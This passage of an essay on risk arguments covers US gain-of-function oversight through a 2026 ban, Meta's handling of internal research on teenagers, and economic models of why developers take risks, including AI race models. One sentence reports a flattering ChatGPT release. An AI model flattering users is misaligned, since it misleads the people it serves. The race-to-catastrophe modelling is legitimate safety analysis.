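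The public could learn little about how the reviewers reasoned. In January 2019 the press reported that the department had approved new experiments. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* objects that the department had neither announced the approvals nor described the process behind them. The advisory board of experts from outside the government only made recommendations. The department that funded the research conducted the decisive review, and participants from other agencies had no vote. Lipsitch and Inglesby had wanted people with no stake in the outcome to direct the risk assessment.

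In May 2024 the White House replaced the framework with a broader policy. It covered pathogens likely to cause moderate as well as severe disease, and removed an exemption for work on vaccines and surveillance. It also dropped the rule that researchers may create a pathogen only if it is a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein considers that rule the most important, because studying a virus that would never otherwise exist adds a danger and protects people from very little. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the New York Times that Lipsitch still gave the policy an A minus, but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about the risky experiments.

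### The case for the research

Supporters argue that nature is a much greater danger than any laboratory. Fouchier notes that influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years over the past century, and experiments could help prepare for the next one. If scientists know which changes let a bird virus spread between mammals, they can look for those changes in wild viruses and start making vaccines against the most threatening strains. Experts at the CDC reported sending teams to Cambodia after finding such changes in viruses there. They also used changes of this kind to judge that another bird flu, H7N9, was an immediate pandemic threat.

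Lipsitch and Inglesby doubt that flagging strains this way improves anyone's decisions, because nobody knows whether the flagged strains are more dangerous than others. The effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus, and the strain that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked a marker that experts had associated with danger. If only a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets were dangerous to people, officials who relied on the ferret results would target the wrong virus at least three times out of four, and the laboratories would still run a quarter of the original risk.

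Supporters also say that the most useful discoveries are often unexpected. Lipsitch and Inglesby accept this, but reply that safer research produces unexpected discoveries too. Their argument is stronger unless somebody can show that dangerous experiments are especially likely to produce such discoveries. The CDC's use of the results does show that the research has some practical value, though nobody has measured how much. A long halt therefore has drawbacks, and *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* warned during the 2014 pause that important work would increasingly go undone as the pause continued.

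### The order of May 2025

The 2024 policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order telling the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order ended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research in countries such as China. It also suspended such research in the United States until the new policy was ready.

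The 2 September deadline passed without a policy. For *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, Britschgi (2025) spoke to Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the NIH until it let him go in August. Nickels saw no practical reason for the delay. He said the internal arguments had been about how much the public should see and whether agencies could obtain exemptions.

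In July 2025 the NIH suspended funding for 40 projects, and even opponents of gain-of-function research criticised its choices. The list included work on bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public, and almost no work on viruses. According to Huxiu's Chinese report *Why new US rules on high-risk pathogen research are controversial* (2026), about half of the projects concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who had praised the order, said the NIH staff in charge of virology had "simply nullified" it by not reporting their projects. Ebright may be wrong about their motives, but the order, like the earlier rules, relied on the NIH to identify risky projects.

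### The ban of July 2026

The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, and the government published it on 28 July. As Galen Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, the policy bars the government from funding research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Researchers and their institutions must attest that their proposals do not meet this definition.

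The policy also creates a single independent board to review doubtful cases for all federal agencies. This answers the old complaint that funders judged their own grants, but researchers and institutions still decide first what might count as dangerous. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* (2026) reports that the board will only make recommendations to the funding agency. Agencies had 90 days to set up the board and 120 to publish guidance. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until both were in place.

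Many scientists fear the definition is too broad. The American Society for Microbiology said the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The health department denies this, saying in its summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that the policy does not prohibit essential medical products and is not intended to impede basic or applied research.

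Lipsitch is also uneasy. He said the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The argument he and Inglesby made in 2014 concerned the creation of new viruses that could cause a pandemic, a tiny part of infectious disease research. But the ban can apply to any pathogen, including one that threatens only crops. It does not cover privately funded laboratories, for which the government has promised only to explore further measures. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that it also does not generally cover work done entirely on computers, even the design of new biological agents.

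### The argument or the politics

When Trump signed the order in May 2025, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that gain-of-function research does not protect people from pandemics and that an accident could cause one. Lipsitch and Inglesby had made much the same case in 2014, with more careful numbers. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), Bhattacharya announced the ban without offering a new estimate of the risk.

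Covid-19 supplied new evidence on one part of the argument, how much harm a pandemic can do. It killed a much smaller share of the people it infected than H5N1 had, and still did enormous damage. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that critics took this as a reason to oversee a wider range of viruses. The advisory board agreed, recommending in 2023 that the rules be extended to moderately dangerous pathogens. This evidence holds wherever the virus came from, but Covid-19 is evidence about how often laboratory accidents start pandemics only if one started it, and that remains unresolved.

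The suspicion that gain-of-function research had created the virus was a powerful political force. Concern about American-funded studies in Wuhan helped to prompt even the Biden administration's 2024 policy, according to University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Under Trump, opponents of the research took charge of it. Bhattacharya and the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had both asserted that such research created the virus. The new evidence about harm can explain why the government widened its reviews in 2024, but the move from review to prohibition probably owes more to the new officials and their beliefs about Wuhan.

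Neither the reviews nor the ban has settled the dispute between Fouchier and his critics. The ban rests on an executive policy, which a later administration could replace, as the current administration replaced the 2024 policy.

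## Internal research without the power to decide: social media and teenagers

The researchers Meta employed to study how Facebook and Instagram affected teenagers could only recommend changes, whereas the officials who reviewed gain-of-function projects could at least refuse to fund them. Meta turned down many of the researchers' proposals, even though several of its most senior executives sometimes agreed with the researchers. Lawsuits have since made many internal emails public, including an argument over one Instagram feature.

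### A ban and its reversal

Instagram's filters change how a face looks in a photo or video. Meta, which was called Facebook until October 2021, wanted them partly because its research suggested that face filters were keeping popular creators on Snapchat, a rival app. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Civil Enforcement Complaint* describes a February 2018 presentation, shared with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, about using new effects to get teenagers to open Instagram's camera every day. The complaint is one side's case, but it quotes the company's documents at length.

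In October 2018 the company asked a Duke University psychologist who specialised in eating disorders and body image to review the research on edited selfies. The psychologist concluded that the risks "far outweigh the benefits". These risks included eating disorders and body dysmorphic disorder, an obsession with minor or imagined flaws in one's appearance. Instagram introduced cosmetic filters anyway. A year later journalists and mental health experts publicly criticised filters that promoted plastic surgery, and the company responded within weeks by temporarily banning them.

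In November 2019 staff proposed a permanent ban on filters that beautify a face in ways only surgery could match, but not on those that turn someone into a cartoon character or an animal. Reuters' *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* describes the options, based on emails shown in court. Instagram's policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep the existing ban while they gathered more data on harm to teenage girls. Nick Clegg, then the company's head of global affairs, warned that people would "rightly" accuse the company of putting growth before responsibility if it lifted the ban. Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, preferred to allow the filters but stop recommending them. The emails described this option as "a notable well-being risk" that would slow user growth less than the ban.

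Andrew Bosworth, who ran the company's work on augmented and virtual reality, also opposed the ban because he thought users would move to apps with fewer restrictions. Instagram's head of public policy replied that the company was talking about encouraging body dysmorphia in young girls. On 30 March 2020, Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, wrote that she hoped the ban could stay.

Within days Zuckerberg cancelled a meeting on the subject and lifted the ban on plastic surgery filters, which he considered "paternalistic", according to the states' federal lawsuit, as reported in *Mark Zuckerberg opposed banning plastic surgery filters* (Aarons and Mekelburg, 2023). He adopted a compromise that let other people make such filters for Instagram, but the company would not make or recommend them. It still banned filters that openly promoted surgery, for example by drawing a surgeon's lines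 on the face.

Press accounts differ on whether the experts Meta consulted worked for the company. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Zuckerberg, Mosseri & Top Tech Execs Testify in Social Media Addiction Trials* refers to 18 of Meta's internal experts. Platformer's *The infinite scroll goes on trial* calls the 18 outsiders, while Hinchliffe (2026), in *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?*, writes of Meta's "own panel", which could mean either. Court records show that they were outsiders, though the exact number is still unclear. Tennessee's complaint quotes the policy head's email about "nearly 20 outside experts and academics", and the federal complaint, according to the Washington State Attorney General, cites a document on consultations with 21 independent experts around the world. Office politics or loyalty to the well-being team therefore can't explain their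 near-unanimous advice.

### "Quite clear evidence"

Zuckerberg explained the decision to a Los Angeles jury on 18 February 2026. Feiner (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg and his Ray-Ban entourage have their day in court* that Zuckerberg saw the filters as a form of expression and wanted "quite clear evidence" of harm before restricting them. He said he had looked at the research on well-being and did not find it compelling.

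Like the Kehoe rule, this put the burden of proof on those who alleged harm. One of them, an executive, had already told him in an email that there would be no hard data to prove causal harm "for many years". She said that she respected his decision but opposed it because of the risks and because her daughter had experienced body dysmorphia. If she was right about the data, requiring clear evidence meant that the filters would stay available for years whether or not they were harmful.

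Zuckerberg's concern for expression had some merit. Many adults want to change how they look in a photograph, and a company that removed everything that might upset someone would remove a great deal. But the experts worried mainly about teenage girls, and the company could have protected them without restricting adults. In 2021 an employee suggested limiting the filters to users over 18, but Tennessee's complaint alleges that the company never did this.

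Zuckerberg heard the warnings and overruled them, which is one form of the deaf effect. The warnings came from trusted colleagues, including the company's second most senior executive, but he set a higher standard of proof than they did and gave more weight to expression.

### What the targets rewarded

Feiner also reports that Zuckerberg denied growth had been a big factor, since the filters were not especially popular. That may be true of his own reasoning, but the emails compared the options partly by their effect on growth, which had been one of the company's main goals for years.

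Almost all of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, and people who spend longer on Instagram see more advertisements. In 2015 Zuckerberg wrote to executives about a goal of increasing teenagers' screen time by 12%, according to Macquarie University's *Zuckerberg borrows Big Tobacco playbook in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Tennessee's complaint quotes a November 2016 document in which "total teen time spent" was still the overall goal, and another that made teenagers the company's top priority for 2017.

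A target like this affects which proposals win, even if everyone in the room cares about teenagers. If a change reduces time spent, managers can measure the loss within weeks, and some team will miss its goal. The benefit to mental health is slower and harder to measure, and there may be no team whose goal depends on it. In April 2025 OpenAI similarly gave good user data more weight than some testers' doubts and released an overly flattering version of ChatGPT.

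In spring 2019 a research director at Meta and then a vice-president warned the leadership that, according to growing evidence, the average effect of its platforms on well-being was "slightly negative". The director's report estimated that 58% of users had at least some difficulty controlling their use. The director asked for money to change the products as well as study them, and predicted that without this funding there would be more findings and "NO product changes". A member of the finance team refused the request on behalf of Zuckerberg and Sandberg. Mosseri said that Instagram would not pay for the work soon either, though later that year he called well-being "the existential question we face".

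Clegg asked Zuckerberg for more investment in August 2021. According to the complaint, he had received no answer by November, when he wrote again. In October, a vice-president in charge of products complained that well-being had received no new funding for 2022. "We've made a lot of progress on research", the executive wrote, but little on getting that research into products.

By contrast, the company kept one existing safety feature, a tool that told people how long they spent on Instagram, even though employees knew by March 2020 that its figures were wrong. The team responsible for retiring old features recommended removing it, but Instagram's head of policy objected that it was their "biggest proof point" on addiction. Concern about well-being did influence this decision, but mainly because the company's reputation was at stake.

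Targets do not fully explain Meta's decisions. Zuckerberg testified that the company had moved away from maximising time spent on its products and now tries to make them more valuable, even when usage falls in the short term. Meta also has a commercial reason to prevent overuse. Teenagers whose use interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram, according to a 2023 Instagram presentation quoted in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

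The company's structure let Zuckerberg settle these disputes alone. In a 2016 message quoted in Tennessee's complaint, Mosseri and a fellow executive described him as the company's "only non-middle-manager", and a third called it "an absolute dictatorship". The well-being staff could therefore persuade much of the leadership without changing the decision.

### What 13- to 15-year-olds reported

In mid-2021 Instagram surveyed its users about bad experiences during the previous seven days. Tennessee's complaint gives these results:

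| In the past seven days on Instagram | Ages 13–15 | All users |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessed bullying | 27.2% | 28.3% |
| Was the target of bullying | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| Received unwanted advances | 13.0% | 11.9% |
| Saw content about self-harm | 8.4% | 6.7% |

Another 19.2% of the youngest group said they had seen unwanted nudity or sexual images, according to *Instagram head pressed on lengthy delay to launch teen safety features*.

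Meta's public reports for the same period gave a very different impression, estimating that only 0.05% to 0.06% of views on Instagram were of content that broke its rules against bullying and harassment. Meta told employees to present this measure, which it calls prevalence, as the most important sign of a healthy online community. Tennessee argues that the reports misled parents. Arturo Béjar, a former director of engineering who had returned as a part-time contractor, agreed and testified that company spokespeople minimised harm whenever they quoted prevalence.

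The two sets of figures can both be accurate. If 0.055% of views show bullying, someone who views 600 posts in a week has a 28% chance of seeing at least one case, because

1 − (1 − 0.00055)^600 ≈ 0.28

The real calculation is more complicated, because bullying is not spread evenly and the survey also counted behaviour that broke no rule. But prevalence mainly measures how well the company enforces its own rules, so a parent who wants to know whether a child is likely to encounter bullying needs the survey.

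Béjar raised this with Zuckerberg, Sandberg, Mosseri and another executive in an email on 5 October 2021. In the released copy, *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences* (Bejar, 2023), he wrote that 51% of Instagram users said they had had a bad or harmful experience in the past week. Only 1% of them reported the content, and the company removed it in 2% of those cases. By these figures, out of every 10,000 people with a bad experience, two would see the content taken down. Béjar says that Zuckerberg did not reply.

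Critics treat the survey as proof that Meta knew its product was dangerous. The campaign group Tech Oversight Project (2026) discusses it under the heading "Meta's Research and Document Deletion Regime". When prosecutors asked Mosseri about the slow arrival of a filter for nude images, he replied that people can send problematic content through any messaging app and that Instagram has to balance safety against privacy. He has a point, because the survey did not show whether teenagers would have met less bullying elsewhere, or how much the experiences hurt them. But it did show that such experiences were common among children aged 13 to 15, and that was enough to justify trying to reduce them.

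### After the leak

On 14 September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published some of Meta's internal research, which Frances Haugen, a former employee, had leaked. According to one slide, 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Mosseri told The Wall Street Journal (2021) that he did not consider the research dirty laundry and was proud of it.

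The next day Zuckerberg wrote to senior executives that recent events had made him wonder whether to change the company's approach to research on social issues. The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* quotes the email. He wrote that Apple did not seem to study such issues and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought people concluded that Meta had more problems because it looked for them and reported more of them. He also said that the company deserved praise for its research, and that not every solution the researchers proposed was reasonable.

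At least two executives wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan called it "the responsible thing to do", but suggested concentrating on problems clearly correlated with the use of Meta's products. Guy Rosen then listed ways to reorganise the work. The mildest was to move researchers on sensitive topics into a central group, where the company could control access to their findings, and the most drastic was to disband those teams and hire outsiders when needed. The executives chose the central group. The Star's *Meta reorganises research department amid scrutiny over findings* (2021) reports that about 50 researchers moved that December, and that the head of research said the change would help them work together.

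The company had already begun to restrict access to sensitive work on 27 August, when it knew the Journal's story was coming. By the end of September only a private group of 66 people could see the results of the survey on bad experiences. In October a new policy required the communications team to review findings before researchers could share them even with colleagues. One researcher called this "a huge moral hazard". Another compared the company's public emphasis on uncertainty with the language of tobacco companies.

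These measures made leaks less likely, but they also made it harder for product managers to learn that a feature was causing problems. Meta later disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, whose job was to consider the harm its products might do. Most of the team's members would do similar work in other departments, according to PC Gamer's *Meta axes internal team responsible for asking 'are we the baddies?'*. They would presumably have less influence there than they would have had as a separate team.

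### What the lawyers advised

Once the lawsuits began, Meta's lawyers became involved in the research. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes four internal documents from November 2022 to July 2023. In two, researchers passed on advice to remove the parts of a study that showed the company knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators might use those findings. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. Judge Yvonne Williams ruled in October 2025 that Meta could not keep the documents secret as legal advice, because there was probable cause to believe it had used that advice to obscure its liability.

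Probable cause is a low standard, and Williams stressed that she had not decided whether Meta had done wrong. Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reports that Meta disputed the ruling and said nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings. Field's *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal judge in California reached the opposite conclusion about certain Meta research documents. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026), business groups argued that Williams's reasoning threatened routine advice on how to limit legal risk. The District of Columbia's appeals court let her ruling stand in July, but only because it found no "clear and indisputable error".

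Former staff have described milder obstacles. Savage (2025), who did research for Meta on young people and virtual reality, told the Senate in written answers that Meta made it difficult to study anyone under 18, but did not accuse the company of a blanket ban on research about children under 13. Savage wrote that legal reviews greatly lengthened the work, although product teams wanted results quickly. Sattizahn (2025) said that Meta had erased data on child grooming and sexual harm. Meta answered that privacy law requires it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent, and Sattizahn replied that the law did not apply to that research.

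### Does social media cause the harm?

Zuckerberg had said that he lacked clear evidence, and scientists do disagree about how much of the decline in teenagers' mental health social media has caused. The leaked slide cannot settle that disagreement, because it covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies and recorded their own opinions of why they felt worse. According to Science News Explores' *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?*, the psychologist Laurence Steinberg said at the time that the company's research did not prove causation but offered clues that proper studies could follow up.

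Surveys of teenagers generally find only a weak link between time on social media and poor mental health. Some of that link may exist because unhappy teenagers use social media more. But a weak average link can also hide serious harm to a minority. Suppose that Instagram lowers the well-being of 5% of teenagers by half a standard deviation, a substantial drop, and has no effect on the rest. Average well-being would then fall by only 0.025 of a standard deviation, which most studies could not detect.

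Experiments in which some people stop using a platform give stronger evidence of causation. According to court filings described in a November 2025 Reuters report (reproduced in Tech Oversight Project, 2025), Meta ended a study of Facebook's effects on mental health after finding "causal" evidence of harm. If the allegation is right, the company abandoned the kind of research that could have met Zuckerberg's standard, though the study concerned Facebook as a whole rather than filters.

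Meta also told the federal court in California that social media addiction does not exist, partly because neither of the two main manuals of mental disorders lists it. The judge replied that an ordinary reader could take a statement that Instagram is not addictive to mean that its design does not lead teenagers to use it compulsively, and that a jury could find this false without an official diagnosis. Meta's internal documents, including a 2019 presentation that described addiction as "common" on Instagram, show what employees believed. That matters a great deal in a case about deception but much less to a scientist trying to measure the effect.

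### Two verdicts and a settlement

In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta. New Mexico had accused the company of misleading people about the safety of its products. Prosecutors played recordings of Meta executives' testimony to show that the company had not disclosed what it knew (Lee, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri's words used against them in never-before-seen videos*). The New Mexico award was $375 million. The state then asked the court to order changes such as age verification and an end to encrypted messaging for minors. Meta called some of the demands technologically impractical and said it might have to withdraw its apps from the state (The Verge, 2026).

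The Los Angeles case concerned one woman, who had started using Instagram at nine and blamed it and YouTube for her depression and body dysmorphia. To hold a company liable, the jurors had to find that it had been negligent and that its product was a substantial factor in her harm. Civil jurors decide what is more likely than not for one person, so their verdict is not evidence about the average teenager. But hundreds of similar lawsuits were pending, and the verdict made them much more dangerous to Meta.

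Meta's main legal defence was Section 230, a federal law that protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post. In April the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the law does not automatically cover claims about how a company designs its own product. The federal judge in California took a narrower view of what the states could sue over but allowed claims about a few features, including those that alter a user's appearance. In June she refused to end the case before trial. In August, according to the California Attorney General (2026), a court dismissed Meta's appeal under Section 230 and declined to delay the trial, which was due to start on 18 August.

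Eight days after that date, 47 states announced a $17.1 billion settlement with Meta. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (2026) lists what the company must do if the courts approve it. Meta must identify users under 13 and keep them off Facebook and Instagram. Teenagers will have a default limit of two hours a day across both apps and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Their accounts will be private by default, their own posts will not show like counts, and the apps will interrupt long sessions with breaks. Meta must also block teenagers from using filters that mimic cosmetic surgery.

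That last change resembles what Instagram's staff had wanted, and it came more than six years after Zuckerberg lifted the ban. The settlement covers far more than filters, so it does not show that he changed his mind about them. Inside the company, a demand for better data had outweighed the researchers' findings. Those findings eventually mattered as evidence for the states' lawyers, because they helped make continuing more expensive for the company than stopping.

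### Do such cases discourage research?

Meta's own documents gave its opponents much of their case. If the company had never studied teenagers, it would have had no survey to hide and no warnings to ignore. Platformer's *Why these Facebook research scandals are different* pointed out in 2021 that an obvious response to the scandal would be to do less research, and Zuckerberg's email about Apple shows that the idea had occurred to him too. The law gives companies another reason to do less. One of Meta's defences was that its public statements were not knowingly false, because the science was uncertain and nobody could show that the speakers knew better. A company can make that argument more easily if it has avoided doing the research.

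But ignorance protects a company only partly, because it can still be negligent about a danger it should have noticed. Tennessee's consumer law also prohibits practices likely to cause injury that people cannot reasonably avoid, and the state says this rule applies regardless of what the company knew.

The legal risk also comes largely from learning about a harm and then doing little about it. Suppose a study has a 40% chance of finding a serious problem, and a company can expect to pay an extra $500 million in court if it finds one and changes nothing. The study then adds $200 million to the company's expected legal costs. If the company would fix the problem, most of that cost disappears, and the study may save it money. The legal risk therefore deters research most when a company suspects a harm that would be very costly to fix, which is also when the public most needs the research.

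Lawmakers could reduce the problem by requiring large platforms to study certain harms and publish the results, since a company would then gain nothing by avoiding such research. Giving independent researchers access would help for the same reason. Neither measure is among the changes to Meta's products that Massachusetts lists.

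## The developer's costs and benefits, and the effect of competitors

Meta agreed to change its products once lawsuits made it expensive not to. A risk argument concerns the total harm, but a developer that weighs its costs this way also considers how much of that harm it would bear itself and what its competitors would do.

### A threshold for stopping

As with leaded petrol, someone who counts all the benefits and harms should stop once p, the probability of harm, exceeds the benefit divided by the harm. A developer may instead count only its own gain, B, and its borne share, s, which is the fraction of the total harm, L, that would fall on it. It then stops once p rises above the threshold

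p* = B / (sL)

If a product would earn its developer $10 billion but might do $1 trillion of harm, a developer that would bear all of the harm would stop once it thought the probability of harm was above 1%. A developer that would bear only 2% of the harm would stop only above 50%. If critics convinced both developers to raise their estimates from 0.5% to 20%, the first would abandon the product, but the second would continue even though it fully agreed with the critics.

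Competitors can raise the threshold further. Replaceability, q, is the probability that someone else would build the same thing if this developer did not. Abstaining then prevents only 1 − q of the expected harm, so the threshold becomes B / (s(1 − q)L):

| | Nobody else would build it (q = 0) | Someone else probably would (q = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer bears all the harm (s = 1) | 1% | 10% |
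| Developer bears 2% of the harm (s = 0.02) | 50% | 500% |

No probability can exceed 100%, so a developer with a threshold of 500% will go ahead whatever anyone proves about p. Critics can change its decision only by changing something else, such as its share of the harm or what its competitors do.

The factor 1 − q applies only to harm that would reach the developer no matter who caused it, such as a pandemic that would reach the staff of every virus laboratory. It does not apply to most legal liability, because victims usually cannot sue a company over a product that only its rival made. Replaceability therefore weakens a developer's fear of the harm itself and its concern for other people, but not its fear of lawsuits.

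The most important thing missing from this model is the benefit to users, who often value a product at far more than they pay for it. Suppose that other people would gain $490 billion from the product, on top of the developer's $10 billion. The product is then worth having, counting everyone's gains and losses, as long as p is below 50%. The developer that bears 2% of the harm stops at 50%, because it also receives 2% of the benefit. The developer that bears all the harm stops at 1%, which is far too soon. Bearing a small share of the harm makes a developer reckless only if that share is smaller than its share of the benefits.

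The model also treats the decision as a choice between going ahead and stopping, although developers can often delay or add safeguards. And it assumes that developers calculate calmly, which people in the experiments on escalation did not do.

### Harm that the developer never pays for

Lawsuits are one of the main ways to make a developer bear the harm it causes, but a company cannot pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that someone with $30,000 will treat a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company worth $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the company can lose no more than $100 million. If a company worth $20 billion caused $1 trillion of harm, it would be bankrupt after paying 2%. A company therefore bears the smallest share of the largest harms, which are the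 subject of arguments about catastrophe.

Shavell considers several remedies, all of them imperfect. If the law required insurance against the full harm, the premium would reflect p × L, and the insurer would have a reason to study the risk argument, which the developer does not. But if the insurer cannot observe how careful the developer is, the insurance removes the developer's remaining reason to take care. The law could instead require minimum assets, but this would shut out some companies that could pay for the harm they are likely to do, though not for the worst case. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds similar drawbacks in both policies. An insurer might also be unable to pay for a harm of $1 trillion.

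Delay also reduces the share of the harm that the developer bears, as DuPont's use of the chemical PFOA shows. DuPont used PFOA to make Teflon, and by 1984 its staff knew that the chemical was toxic and built up in human blood. That year they found it in drinking water near the company's plant in West Virginia. Executives met to choose between giving up PFOA, installing an incinerator to cut emissions, and carrying on as before. They understood that the medical and legal departments wanted to stop. They carried on without the incinerator, and the company more than doubled production.

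Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used internal documents that emerged in lawsuits to reconstruct DuPont's choice of whether to build an incinerator. In 1984 money, the incinerator would have cost about $19 million to build and run. A deliberately low estimate of the cost of illness from the pollution among 70,000 local people is $369 million. DuPont paid about $1.1 billion, nearly all of it in 2005 or later. At 1984 interest rates, the company could have covered those payments by setting aside about $100 million. The incinerator was therefore worth buying for shareholders only if the chance of having to pay was above 19%, and Shapira and Zingales doubt that the executives thought it was that high. If DuPont had expected to bear even 6% of the cost of the harm, the incinerator would have been the cheaper choice.

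None of the documents shows the executives making this calculation. The memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that PFOA was not a health hazard at low doses over long periods, so the executives may have doubted the warning. But the company also chose not to study the question further, and it had little financial reason to investigate because so little was at stake for its shareholders.

### Racing for a prize

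Competition can make developers take large risks even if they would lose everything in a disaster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest ability minus safety. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

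A team that cuts its precautions slightly is a little more likely to win, but also a little more likely to cause a disaster if it does. If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, n teams settle at a safety level of μ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. Here e is the enmity between teams, and μ is how much skill matters relative to cutting corners. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster, and five teams raise that chance to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions. A higher μ also makes the race safer, because cutting corners then gives a team less of an advantage.

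Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' abilities increases the danger. When two teams with e and μ equal to 1 know each other's abilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The leading team can relax only when it is far ahead, and it now knows when its rival is close behind.

Every team in this model already knows the probability of disaster, so critics have no one to persuade of the risk. Both teams would be better off if both took full precautions, since each would still win half the time and neither would cause a disaster. But a team that did so alone would probably lose. This result assumes that precautions always slow a team down. If safety work also makes a product more useful, as it sometimes does, teams have less reason to cut it.

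Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares the effect of competition with the effect of the share of the loss that a developer bears. Gan considers three companies working towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the total. If they race, they reach it in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three follow the common rule that is best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

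Gan also considers intermediate cases, removing one cause of the race at a time. If speed no longer helps a company win the commercial prize, but each company still counts only its own loss, the chance of catastrophe is 12%. If companies still compete, but each counts all the danger its own research adds, the chance is 33%. The share of the difference that competition explains depends on which cause Gan removes first, and averages about 65%. If each company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the companies would put more computing power into the race, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%.

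The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. These figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model cannot show how strong competition really is. It also leaves out the benefits to users, so the slow pace is best for the companies but not necessarily for society.

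People may respond to risk even less than such models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but riskier for the player. Their choices depended on how the race was going rather than on the level of risk or their own attitude to it.

### The most optimistic developer

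A dangerous project can go ahead even if no developer is greedy or afraid of losing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who could each take some action alone and who all want what is best for everyone. Each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of whether the action would do more good than harm. If it would really do harm, it still happens as soon as one person overestimates it enough. When each of N people has a probability a of making this mistake, the chance that at least one of them acts is

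1 − (1 − a)^N

Suppose ten developers are each 50% likely to judge a project acceptable, and critics then publish a powerful argument that lowers this to 10%. The critics have won over most of the undecided developers, but the chance that at least one proceeds has fallen only from 99.9% to 65%. To get it down to 10%, they would have to reduce each developer's chance of approving the project to about 1%.

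The formula assumes that the developers judge independently. Real developers read the same research and hire from one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and the true chance is lower than 65%. Even so, the developers that critics see ignoring an argument are the ones it failed to persuade, and those it convinced may never have started. The curse also makes developers replaceable, since each of the ten can calculate a 61% chance that at least one of the other nine will proceed.

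Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should share their evidence, discount their own optimism or accept a group decision such as a majority vote. One of their examples is the pause in recombinant DNA research before Asilomar. They concede that history might not have gone better if everyone had conformed, because much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, builds on that concession. Its objection is weaker for actions that others cannot reverse, such as releasing a new pathogen.

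### When the developers would die too

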